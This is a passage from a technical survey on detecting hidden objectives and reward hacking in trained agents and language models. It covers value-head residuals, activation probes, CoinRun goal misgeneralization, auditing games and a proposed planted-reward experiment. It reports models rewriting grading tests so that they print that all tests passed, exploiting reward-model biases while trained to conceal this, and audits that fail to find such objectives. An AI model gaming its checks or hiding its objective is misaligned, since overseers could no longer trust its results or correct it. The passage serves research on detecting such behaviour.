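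Some evidence is more favourable to critics. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics gave the highest value to the best of several possible next passages for an unfinished answer. Ordinary critics did so 60.4% of the time with two candidates and 20.4% with eight, compared with 50% and 12.5% for guessing. In this test, then, the critics contained some of the information an examiner needs to compare two actions in the same state.

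Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, repeating each size ten times. The error barely changed with size but varied sharply between repetitions. The researchers suggest that a network that outputs its estimate in one pass cannot perform enough sequential computation to predict how an answer will end. Critics that wrote out their reasoning first had lower errors, which also fell with size. These critics picked the best of two candidates 71.1% of the time and the best of eight 33.2% of the time.

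These critics give whole-number scores from 0 to 10, which is too coarse for a token-by-token check. Kang and colleagues set β to 0.0005 for their mathematics experiments. At that β, if training doubled a token's probability, that token should raise the soft value by only 0.00035. Rounding to the nearest tenth would hide such a change, and the average errors of the PPO critics were hundreds of times larger. With β this small, the residual consists almost entirely of the head's prediction errors, and the policy's probabilities hardly affect it.

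Averaging over many occurrences of the same token removes random errors but not systematic ones. If a head consistently misses a certain kind of mistake, the average residual at those mistakes will be wrong no matter how many examples the examiner collects.

Sampling completions would give better values, but it cannot replace the head, because the examiner has to score the completions with the reward the developers describe. That reward leaves out any hidden bonus the head learned to predict. A gap between the head's estimates and the sampled values could therefore reveal a hidden reward, but only if the gap is larger than the head's ordinary errors.

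### CoinRun: a policy and a critic that disagree

The clearest case of a policy and value head learning different things comes from small game-playing agents studied in 2021 and 2022. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to pass obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Collecting the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

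The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The policy and value heads shared an image-processing network. The discount factor was 0.999 and the entropy bonus weight was 0.01. Training rescaled the rewards, so an examiner would have to undo the rescaling before comparing the value head's predictions with the coin's reward of 10.

Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. Placing the coin randomly in as few as 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

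In 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, the value head's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The head had learned to predict reward from the agent's position near the end, which worked in training because the coin was always there.

So far, both heads could have learned that reaching the end wall is good. The next test replaced the wall with one the agent could pass through. The value head's prediction peaked just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed it. A policy that followed these predictions would stop at the wall or return to it. The agent instead went straight through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

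The difference between soft and plain value cannot explain this. With the entropy bonus in the loss, a converged policy favours the action that leads to the higher plain value, and the entropy correction is the same for every action in a state. If the head predicted 8 at the wall and 5 beyond it, the formula would give an implied reward of about 3 for passing through. But no training level had such a wall, so training never gave that reward. The residual would reflect a real difference in how the two heads extrapolate.

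Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to move right and the critic learned to value being at the wall. Neither learned the intended goal of reaching the coin. They suggest that policies and critics have different inductive biases, meaning they tend to learn different patterns from the same data.

The heads' different tasks may explain some of this. In most training states, moving right was a good choice, so the policy could do well without detecting the end of the level. The value head had to predict how likely the agent was to survive and how soon the reward would arrive, and the end wall was a useful landmark for that. Since moving right always brought the agent closer to the wall in training, the rewards did not push either head toward the other's rule.

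A later retraining supports the finding about the policy. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the same number of levels and training steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the agent's small advantage over the program to its skill at avoiding enemies and obstacles.

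They did not examine the disagreement between the policy and the value head, and their test does not address it. Jumping against a solid wall is consistent with both the policy's rule and the critic's, so telling the two rules apart required a wall that the agent could pass through.

When the two heads disagree, one of them may still be right. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function. Someone who inferred the policy's goal from that critic would wrongly conclude that the policy was pursuing the intended goal.

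## Looking for value estimates inside the policy network

The CoinRun agents had a value head that their policy did not follow, and models trained with GRPO have no value head. A value estimate inside the policy network would avoid both problems. Researchers look for one with probes, which are small models trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations.

The simplest probe is linear. If h(s) is the list of activations in one layer when the network processes state s, the probe's output is

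v(s) = w · h(s) + b

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. For a supervised probe, the examiner runs the policy from many states, records the return of each run, and minimizes the squared difference between v(s) and that return. A probe that fits well predicts the state's value. An unsupervised probe has no such labels. Its training minimizes violations of a condition that true values must satisfy, in the hope that nothing else in the network satisfies it.

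### A symmetry condition in Pong

In 2024 Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried both kinds of probe on agents trained with PPO to play the video game Pong. They mostly studied an agent with separate networks for the policy and the value. Their unsupervised probe relied on the game being zero-sum, so a position worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. They recorded games, fed each position to the network from both players' perspectives, and trained the probe to make its two outputs add to zero. A probe that always outputs zero would satisfy this condition, so a second term in the loss penalizes outputs near zero.

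The unsupervised probe found value in the last layer of the value network, but in the policy network it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. These features satisfy the condition as well as value does. For example, a feature that is 1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 otherwise changes sign with the perspective and is never near zero. Changing the weight of the second term did not help much, and the ball features also dominated the middle layers.

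The supervised probes found value estimates in the policy network, but they were trained on the value head's outputs rather than on returns. Those outputs were poor labels, since the value head rated most positions as roughly even until the ball had passed the agent. Dumas and colleagues judged the probes from videos of games and did not score them against returns or the value head's outputs, so their results do not show how accurate any of the probes were.

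### Bellman consistency as the condition

Most tasks have no opponent to supply a symmetry. When a reader asked about single-player games, one of the researchers posted notes by a co-author, Robert Klassert, that proposed the Bellman equation as the condition. The main term of the loss is the average over recorded steps of

[v(s) − (r + γv(s'))]²

A second term fits the probe to observed returns. A third favours varied outputs, because a constant output nearly satisfies the equation when rewards are rare. The last term compares the policy with noisy versions of itself, each with its own probe, and requires the original policy to have the higher value.

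In the two-step task, suppose the examiner uses only the first step, which gives no reward. The equation is then v(S) = 0.693 v(A) + 0.307 v(B), which can hold for any values of A and B. If outputs must lie between −1 and 1, the third term tends to push A and B to opposite ends of that range, but it doesn't determine which is higher. The comparison with a noisy policy that moves left half the time does determine this, because it requires the original policy to have the higher value. With A at 1 and B at −1, the original policy has a value of 0.386 at S and the noisy one has a value of 0. With the signs reversed, the original has a value of −0.386, which breaks the requirement. This works only by assuming that the policy is good at getting what it seeks, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of assumption can't be derived from observation.

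The reader objected that a loss containing the true reward is "cheating". The reader suggested studying how a feature affects behaviour instead, but that makes it hard to separate what happens from what the agent expected to happen. The objection is serious for an examiner looking for a hidden objective, because the examiner would have to use the documented reward for r, and that reward omits the hidden objective.

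### Neurons that predict success

Researchers have looked for value estimates in language models using supervised probes and temporal-difference (TD) errors. A TD error, r + γv(s') − v(s), is the amount by which a step turned out better than the value estimate predicted. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for TD errors and value estimates in Llama 3 70B as it solved reinforcement learning problems given in its prompt.

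Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, cite the soft Bellman equations as a reason to expect value information inside a capable policy, though they present this link as motivation, not proof. They look for plain value, the probability that the model's answer will be correct.

Xu and colleagues' probe is a small two-layer network that takes the activations from one layer of the language model as input. Training reduces the squared TD errors along each answer, with a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then rank the activations, which they call neurons, by the size of the probe's weights on them, and remove the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons as with all of them. They call the remaining ones "value neurons".

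Before the model had written anything, predictions from value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67 (guessing gives 0.5) across four models and two benchmarks. Predictions from question length alone reached 0.62. At the end of the answer, the AUROC for value neurons was mostly above 0.8.

A second set of results is more relevant to the implied reward, which depends on how value changes from one step to the next. Xu and colleagues estimated the value at the end of each paragraph by sampling completions, and trained another probe to predict the change across the paragraph. They named the neurons behind these predictions dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. Although they kept only changes larger than 0.3, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes averaged 0.28 across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

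The predictions were still useful for choosing among four candidate paragraphs at each point in a solution. Averaged over three models, choosing this way gave 72.3% accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 63.5% for choosing the paragraph with the highest log-ratio between the trained model and its base model. At a soft optimum with a reward only at the end, that log-ratio is proportional to the rise in soft value, so it should have beaten random choice. This suggests that the models' activations contain information about value that their log-ratios do not reflect, although this conclusion depends on the base model being the right reference.

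Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers tested. Accuracy was 74.6% after zeroing the same number of random neurons, and 76.4% after zeroing neurons that a similar probe had selected for predicting the next token. The table shows the effect of zeroing value neurons in the second layer on other tasks.

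| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

These neurons matter for reasoning, but the drop does not show that the model uses them as estimates of value. Removing anything that long calculations depend on would cause a similar drop without affecting questions that need only a short answer. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They note that the selected neurons might change if the probe were trained on different answers, and that some may simply be neurons with unusually large activations.

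### Predicting reward during training

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic with a linear probe. Its training method, POISE, samples two answers to each prompt. For each answer, the probe predicts the prompt's average reward from the policy's activations near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, along with the average entropy of the model's token choices. POISE uses each prediction as the baseline for the other answer. The probe keeps training on recent answers as the policy changes.

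With Qwen3-4B on a set of mathematics problems, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.870 with the average reward of eight answers and had an average error of 0.141. A separate critic as large as the policy had a correlation of 0.676 and an average error of 0.262. Across four models and five datasets, the probe had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 comparisons. On GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, the probe's correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.84. The probe's accuracy also remained stable while POISE trained Qwen3-4B.

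The comparison favours the probe, because the critic was given only the prompt while the probe was also given a finished answer. In a separate test on similar problems, a probe given only the prompt's activations had a correlation of 0.569, lower than the critic's. Entropy alone reached 0.780, and calculating it requires only the model's output probabilities. Much of what the probe detects may therefore be the model's uncertainty rather than a separate estimate of value.

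POISE predicts one value per prompt, and Choi and colleagues leave token-level values to future work. To find where in an answer a reward occurs, an examiner needs the values of unfinished answers, which critics trained alongside the policy estimated poorly.

### A probe finds what its labels describe

High probe accuracy would not show that the policy optimizes the reward the probe predicts. Suppose a policy network for the two-step task has three activations, one for each of S, A and B, and each is 1 in its own state and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe can then assign any value to each state. For the system that receives an extra reward of 1 for either action at B, a probe trained on the documented rewards gives B a plain value of 0.731, while one trained on the actual rewards gives 1.731. Both match their training labels exactly. A third probe could just as accurately predict a penalty of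 10 for entering B, even though the system never received one.

An examiner who doesn't know about the extra reward can train only the first probe. Even after the examiner corrects the probe's output to soft value, the residuals are 0.45 for moving right, −0.55 for moving left and zero at B. The system with a bonus for moving right has the same policy and documented rewards, so it produces the same residuals, and the probe cannot distinguish the two systems.

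The value neurons that Xu and colleagues found in language models illustrate the problem, because the base model already had many of them before this reinforcement learning. The top 1% of neurons in the base model and the top 1% in its trained version had an overlap of 0.28, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. A network that has learned to recognize good mathematics will contain information about correctness whether or not anyone has rewarded it for correct answers.

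A policy network can also contain information about value when the policy acts against it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three language models in a small grid with obstacles and in a simulated online shop, without training the models on either. In the grid, they defined an action's value by how close it brought the agent to the goal, measured along the shortest path on the part of the map revealed so far. In the shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product from 40 sampled continuations. They then trained linear probes to rank the actions.

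The probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of grid states, depending on the model. The model chose the best move while the probe missed it in at most 1.8%. In the shop, the corresponding ranges were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. Some of this asymmetry is expected because only the probes were trained on the correct rankings. Luo and colleagues found that the grid probe also succeeded where the agent had to take a detour, so it was not just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal. But the revealed map was also easy to read from the activations, so the probe may have computed part of the value from the map instead of finding a value that the model had computed.

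One safeguard is a control task, which trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe does equally well on those, its success reflects its own flexibility rather than what the network represents. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses this safeguard in tasks where an agent must steer a hidden machine into an accepting state. One task gives a reward only if the number of 1s in a sequence ends up even. Agents trained with a weak method did no better than random play, and a probe could not recover whether the count so far was odd or even, although the same type of network learned this perfectly from direct supervision. This negative result is informative because an agent that doesn't track the count cannot have a value estimate that depends on it.

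### Changing the activations

A causal test changes the activations that a probe reads and measures whether the network's actions change. Allchin edits the activations as though the hidden machine were in a different state, then checks whether the agent's action changes as the machine's rules predict. Allchin compares this with an edit of the same size in a random direction, because almost any large disturbance can alter behaviour.

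*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) studied a model with half a billion parameters, trained to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.98. To test whether the probe's direction affected the answers, Yeung and Ramaswamy pushed the activations along it at three strengths and compared the resulting accuracy with that of equally strong random pushes. The differences were −7, +2 and −3 percentage points over 97 unfinished answers, so pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect beyond that of a random push.

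They then trained the model further with the probe's output as its reward. Accuracy fell by 25 points, as the model exploited features of style that the probe had associated with correctness. Afterwards, pushing along the same direction gave an accuracy 8 points higher than a random push, while pushing along another direction that also predicted correctness had almost no effect. This is only weak evidence that a causal test can pick out the quantity that training optimized, because the first test had already produced a difference of 7 points with no apparent cause.

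Luo and colleagues also found that changing the activations just enough to alter the probe's reading by a chosen amount had little effect on the models' preferences. A second method, which learns how activations differ between situations with different values and then adds the corresponding difference, shifted preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Neither random edits nor edits learned from shuffled data matched it. Using this method to guide Qwen2.5-7B raised success in the grid from 14% to 30%, though part of the gain may have come from a rule that replaced impossible moves with the probe's best valid one.

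The better edits may have changed more than value. In the grid, Luo and colleagues learned these edits by comparing observations where a cell was blocked with matching ones where it was free. The difference in activations therefore includes information about the wall, so an agent that turns away may be responding to that information rather than to a lower value.

Editing the environment is another way to separate the two. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this in Crafter, a survival game in which an agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. If a value function has only learned that diamonds go with reward, adding a diamond will raise its output whether or not the agent has the pickaxe. If it reflects what the agent can do, the output should rise much more when the agent has the pickaxe. The same edits could test a probe of the policy network, and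 the examiner could check whether the agent's actions change along with the probe's reading.

In the causal test, raising a soft optimizer's estimate of B by 1 in the two-step task should raise its log-odds of moving right by 1/β. At β = 1, this raises π(R) from 0.307 to 0.546. If the probability hardly changes, the policy does not use that estimate, however accurately the probe reads it. Luo and colleagues measured how much the log-odds of two actions changed per unit of steering. An examiner who knew β could compare such a slope with 1/β.

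### Using a probed value in the check

A probe that passed this test would still need training labels that don't determine the outcome in advance. Labels from the documented reward omit the hidden part of the reward. Fitting the probe to the policy's own log-probabilities instead would make every policy pass the zero-reward test.

The examiner could instead train the probe on tasks where they are sure of the reward, then use it where a hidden reward is possible. In the two-step task, they would train the probe on other states and apply it at B. If the network represents expected reward in the same way everywhere, the probe's reading for the system with the extra reward would be 1 higher than expected from the documented reward. That reading, corrected for future entropy, could then replace V(B) in the implied-reward formula.

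Some evidence suggests that probes carry over between tasks. Xu and colleagues trained one on MATH500 and used it to predict success on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, where it had an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.66 for question length. But both benchmarks reward correct answers to mathematics problems, so this does not show that the probe would respond to a different kind of reward. Xu and colleagues suggest that gaps between internal value estimates and behaviour might help reveal when a model is adapting to being evaluated, but say the idea still needs direct testing. To test the method, an examiner could take a model trained with a known bonus on some tasks, fit the probe only on the other tasks, and measure whether the probe's output rises where the bonus applies.

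## Which hidden objectives and reward hacks the check would expose

Whether the check reveals a hidden reward depends on when that reward arrives and on which rewards the value head learned to predict. In the two-step task, training secretly adds 1 for moving right in one of the two systems with undocumented rewards, and 1 for each action at B in the other. The examiner believes the original rewards still apply. The value head learns either from the stated rewards alone or from all the rewards used in training.

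### A hidden bonus and two kinds of value head

Both additions produce the same policy, with π(L) = 0.454 and π(R) = 0.546. The table shows the soft Bellman residuals, which are always zero at A.

| Hidden reward | Head learned from | L at S | R at S | Each action at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For moving right | Stated rewards | −0.424 | 0.576 | 0 |
| At B | Stated rewards | −0.424 | 0.576 | 0 |
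| For moving right | All rewards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| At B | All rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A head that learned from the stated rewards still returns the original values. For moving left, log π is −0.791, so the implied reward is −0.791 + 2.494 − 2.127 = −0.424. The same calculation for moving right gives 0.576. Training never gave either reward, but they differ by 1, which is the size of the bonus.

The gap does not show where the bonus arrived. The first two rows are identical, so with this kind of head the hidden reward appears at the first move even when training gave it at B. Poor training can also produce a gap. If the head keeps predicting the stated rewards but adjusts to the new policy, V(S) falls to 2.371 and the residuals become −0.546 and 0.454. These residuals average zero under the policy, as they do when training stops early.

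A head that learned from all the rewards gives the correct reward in the correct place. To recognize the 1 as a hidden bonus, the examiner has to know that moving right should earn no reward. This is easy to know for a language model with a single reward at the end, since earlier tokens should carry no reward apart from the known divergence penalty. It is harder to know for a robot whose reward combines several terms at every step.

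In the last row, the discrepancy appears only at B, which corresponds to the last token of a language model's answer. When β is small, that token's log-ratio contributes almost nothing, so the examiner is effectively comparing the value head's forecast of the score with the stated score. The examiner could therefore detect such a bonus without using the policy's probabilities.

### Value heads from before the hidden reward

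A value head can lack the hidden reward because someone changed the policy after the head finished training, or because the examiner saved the head from an earlier checkpoint. If the policy and value heads share a network body, training the policy further also changes the value head's output, so the examiner has to run the old head with the old body.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses older value estimates in this way during training. Its method, MCVL, is for agents that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. When a new step gives an unexpected reward, MCVL trains one copy of the agent with that step and another without it. It then runs both copies and scores them with the reward model and value function the agent had before the new step. If the copy trained with the step scores lower, MCVL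 discards the step.

Suppose an agent in the two-step task has learned the stated rewards and then encounters the bonus for moving right. By its old estimates, a copy fully trained on the bonus would earn 1.198 on average, and a copy trained without it would earn 1.445. MCVL would therefore discard the step with the bonus.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In one grid world, the agent is meant to push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5, and an agent that keeps collecting it moves the box down. Ordinary agents exploited such flaws. In all seven tasks, agents with MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

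The old estimates have to come from data without hacks. In the box task, 300 steps of training on such data were enough in every run, but without any, MCVL gave no protection. Much of the benefit may come from the old reward model rather than the value function. Agents whose reward model was frozen after this early training matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

One variant, which compared the policy before and after a single update, did not reliably prevent hacking. Opryshko and colleagues explain that the policy changes only once the critic has begun to assign high value to the new behaviour, and by then the critic and the reward model both score it highly. An examiner who has only the final policy and the final value head faces the same problem. Value heads saved throughout training would give the examiner something to compare them with.

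### When the policy and the head learn the same flaw

Suppose the two-step task describes a coding agent, and the action that earns 2 at A is editing the tests that grade its program. The developers meant this action to earn nothing. The policy and the value head both learn from this reward of 2, so all the residuals are zero if the examiner uses the training reward. If the examiner uses the intended reward, the residual for editing the tests is 2. But an examiner who knows that editing the tests should earn nothing could find the flaw without a value head, by comparing the training reward with the intended one.

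A nonzero residual against the intended reward does not prove reward hacking either. In one version of Skalse and colleagues' cleaning-robot example, the owner cares equally about three rooms, but the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, so the residual for cleaning the kitchen, the third room, is −1. Yet if the robot chooses a fixed set of rooms, raising its proxy reward never lowers its true reward.

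MCVL has the same limitation. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat that circles to collect bonus items. If the reward model has learned to reward collecting these items, MCVL will accept a policy that does nothing else.

In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) use information that the reward lacks. They trained two language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that runs the tests. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. A program that passed only because the model had rewritten that function therefore earned 3.5, the same as a correct solution. An accurate value head would have predicted 3.5 for both, but these models had no value head because they were trained with GRPO.

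At first the models often rewrote the tests, but included checks that their own programs failed. They then turned to solving the problems, with little success. After about 25 training steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with a printed message that all tests had passed.

To detect this, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. One sentence in each pair describes exploiting a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other describes serving the measure's purpose. They averaged the difference between the models' activations on the two kinds of sentence over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut direction". In all 20 remaining pairs, activations on the exploiting sentence lay further along this direction than activations on the other sentence. A response's shortcut score is how far its activations lie along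 this direction.

The average score rose with the rate of hacking during training but stayed stable when the models could not rewrite the tests. Similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed the rate of hacking less closely.

Wu and Tang then used the score to change the reward, multiplying it by 1 − ασ(z) for responses with above-average scores. Here z is how many standard deviations the score is above the group average, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and α sets the strength of the change. The table gives results for α = 2. The share of problems solved comes from tests in which the models could not rewrite anything.

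| Model | Training | Hacking rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Could rewrite tests | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Could rewrite tests, with penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Could not rewrite tests | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Could rewrite tests | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Could rewrite tests, with penalty | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Could not rewrite tests | 1.9% | 6.8% |

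The strength of the penalty mattered a great deal. With α = 1, Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0% of the time, which may be because the penalized reward stayed positive. For any positive z, σ(z) is above one half, so α = 1 only shrinks the reward, while α = 2 makes it negative.

The shortcut direction can detect a hack that the policy and the value head both favour, because the sentence pairs describe what counts as cheating. For the same reason, a hidden objective that involves no cheating, such as favouring one manufacturer in product reviews, might not raise the shortcut score. The evidence covers only one kind of hack in two small models.

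### Goals that coincide in training and separate later

Suppose the better action at A is to open the left door, which is always green during training. A policy that prefers left doors and one that prefers green doors have the same probabilities and values. All the residuals are zero for both, however many training states the examiner measures.

The examiner paints the right door green instead. The reward is still 2 for the left door and 0 for the right, but a policy that prefers green opens the right door with probability 0.881. If the value head has also learned to rely on colour, it still outputs 2.127 at A, and the residuals are 2 for the right door and −2 for the left. If the head correctly predicts this policy's soft value, it outputs 0.604, and the residuals are 0.477 for the right door and −3.523 for the left.

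The gap between the two doors is 4 in both cases and comes entirely from the policy. The value head only shows whether it learned the same wrong rule. Langosco and colleagues found that the policy and the value head in CoinRun had learned different rules, which became visible only in altered levels.

The examiner therefore has to guess which goals might coincide and build a situation where they lead to different behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this for two important goals, doing what the developers want and doing whatever the grader rewards. In training, both mostly lead to the same behaviour.

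Their method changes what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of the model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write programs, and the measure is

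grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the developer prefers them

A large positive gap means that the model favors what the grader prefers. Comparing sets of documents matters because one set alone could make a model write more comprehensions just by mentioning them often.

Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. In checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before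 any safety training, the gap grew as reinforcement learning continued.

This is stronger evidence about a model's objective than agreement between its policy and value head on training data, because the two goals lead to different behaviour. It works without a value head, but the researchers had to suspect this objective before they could test for it.

### Audits of planted objectives

Auditors often don't know what to suspect. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit biases in the reward models that score language model responses, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

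Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for responses that recommend films or give numbers with needless decimal places. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The preferred response in each pair exploited more of the biases. The model also became more likely to exploit five biases left out of the DPO pairs. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective.

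After that, questioning the model almost never produced a confession. Having it write the user's next message or complete a text about an assistant's strange behaviour also failed, though both methods had sometimes worked on Anthropic's original model. A sparse autoencoder did find a feature that became active where the model exploited a bias, both when it recommended films and when it added needless decimals. The researchers did not test whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

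Suppose developers trained the film-recommending model with PPO and a reward model that scores whole responses. The reward for recommending a film would arrive at the last token, so an examiner could find a discrepancy only there, and only by using a score that doesn't favor film recommendations. The DPO version has no value head, but an examiner could compare the log-ratios of responses with and without a recommendation.

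*AuditBench* tests auditing tools on a wider range of hidden behaviours. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or writing programs that only work on the given tests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Further training by one of two methods made each model less likely to confess. The stronger method also penalized confessions directly.

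The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess was enough for the investigation to count as a success.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts to write the user's message | 53.2% |
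| Many responses with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to generate varied prompts. Tools that read or changed internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

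On the model that wrote programs to pass only the given tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. An unusual residual could likewise show that a model gains something at certain tokens, but the auditor would still have to work out what those tokens have in common.

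Sheshadri and colleagues planted these behaviours without reinforcement learning, so there was no hidden reward to recover. The reward implied by one of these models would describe a habit learned by imitation. If the developers had kept a value head from earlier reinforcement learning, the comparison would resemble those in the first two rows of the first table, where the policy changed after the head learned its values.

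### The state of direct evidence

No published study appears to have run the full check on a trained system to find a hidden objective. The nearest precedent is the CoinRun study, which compared the agent's movements with the head's predictions but did not calculate an implied reward.

Other work uses parts of the check. Beigi and colleagues, Bou and colleagues, and MacDermott and colleagues use behavioural methods without a value head. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) uses the equation for whole responses to train models rather than to examine them.

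Results on other warning signs suggest that a real test would need careful controls. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes an attempt to detect reward hacking from records of a small language model playing Wordle, a word-guessing game. Seven training runs with flawed rewards failed to produce a lasting hack, so the author had a scripted player demonstrate one and trained the model to copy it. The best resulting hacker solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53.0%, but its score for solving them quickly fell from 0.245 to 0.207. Six statistical warning signs responded to the hackers, but none passed a test for being specific to hacking when the author compared the hackers with a harmless policy that had changed about as much. The study used one model and one random seed.

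The KL divergence from the reference model has a similar weakness. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that developers routinely track it, yet policies severely exploit reward models even under strict limits on divergence.

### An experiment with a planted reward

Researchers could test the check directly by planting a known reward and asking an examiner to find it. They could begin in small environments where they can calculate the right answer. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) describes tasks with known optimal solutions, in which the ordinary Bellman residual certifies that a policy is optimal. Researchers could build similar tasks with soft-optimal solutions, add a hidden reward and measure how residuals change as the networks become less accurate.

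The researchers would train a language model with PPO at a fixed β and keep every checkpoint. They would use a separate network for the value head and include the divergence penalty in the rewards it learns from, so that it predicts soft value. The stated reward could be 1 for a correct answer to a math problem, and the hidden reward could be 0.05 for using a certain harmless phrase, counted once per answer so that the model doesn't gain by repeating it.

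| Version | Training | Expected residual if the head is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Stated reward only | About 0 everywhere |
| Immediate bonus | 0.05 when the phrase first appears | 0.05 at the phrase |
| Final bonus | 0.05 added to the final score | 0.05 at the last token |
| Late bonus | Immediate bonus added after the head stops learning | A gap of 0.05 between using the phrase and not using it |
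| Imitation | Clean model copies texts with the phrase | A gap where the phrase becomes more likely |
| Harmless change | Stated reward, different random seed | About 0 everywhere |

The comparison between the immediate and final bonuses would be decisive because, as with the two systems in the two-step task, ideal training would produce identical policies and only the value heads would differ. The examiner would receive one model of each kind and have to say which is which. With ten pairs, someone guessing at random would get nine or more right about 1% of the time. A second examiner should do the same task without the value heads, because in practice the two rewards might produce different policies.

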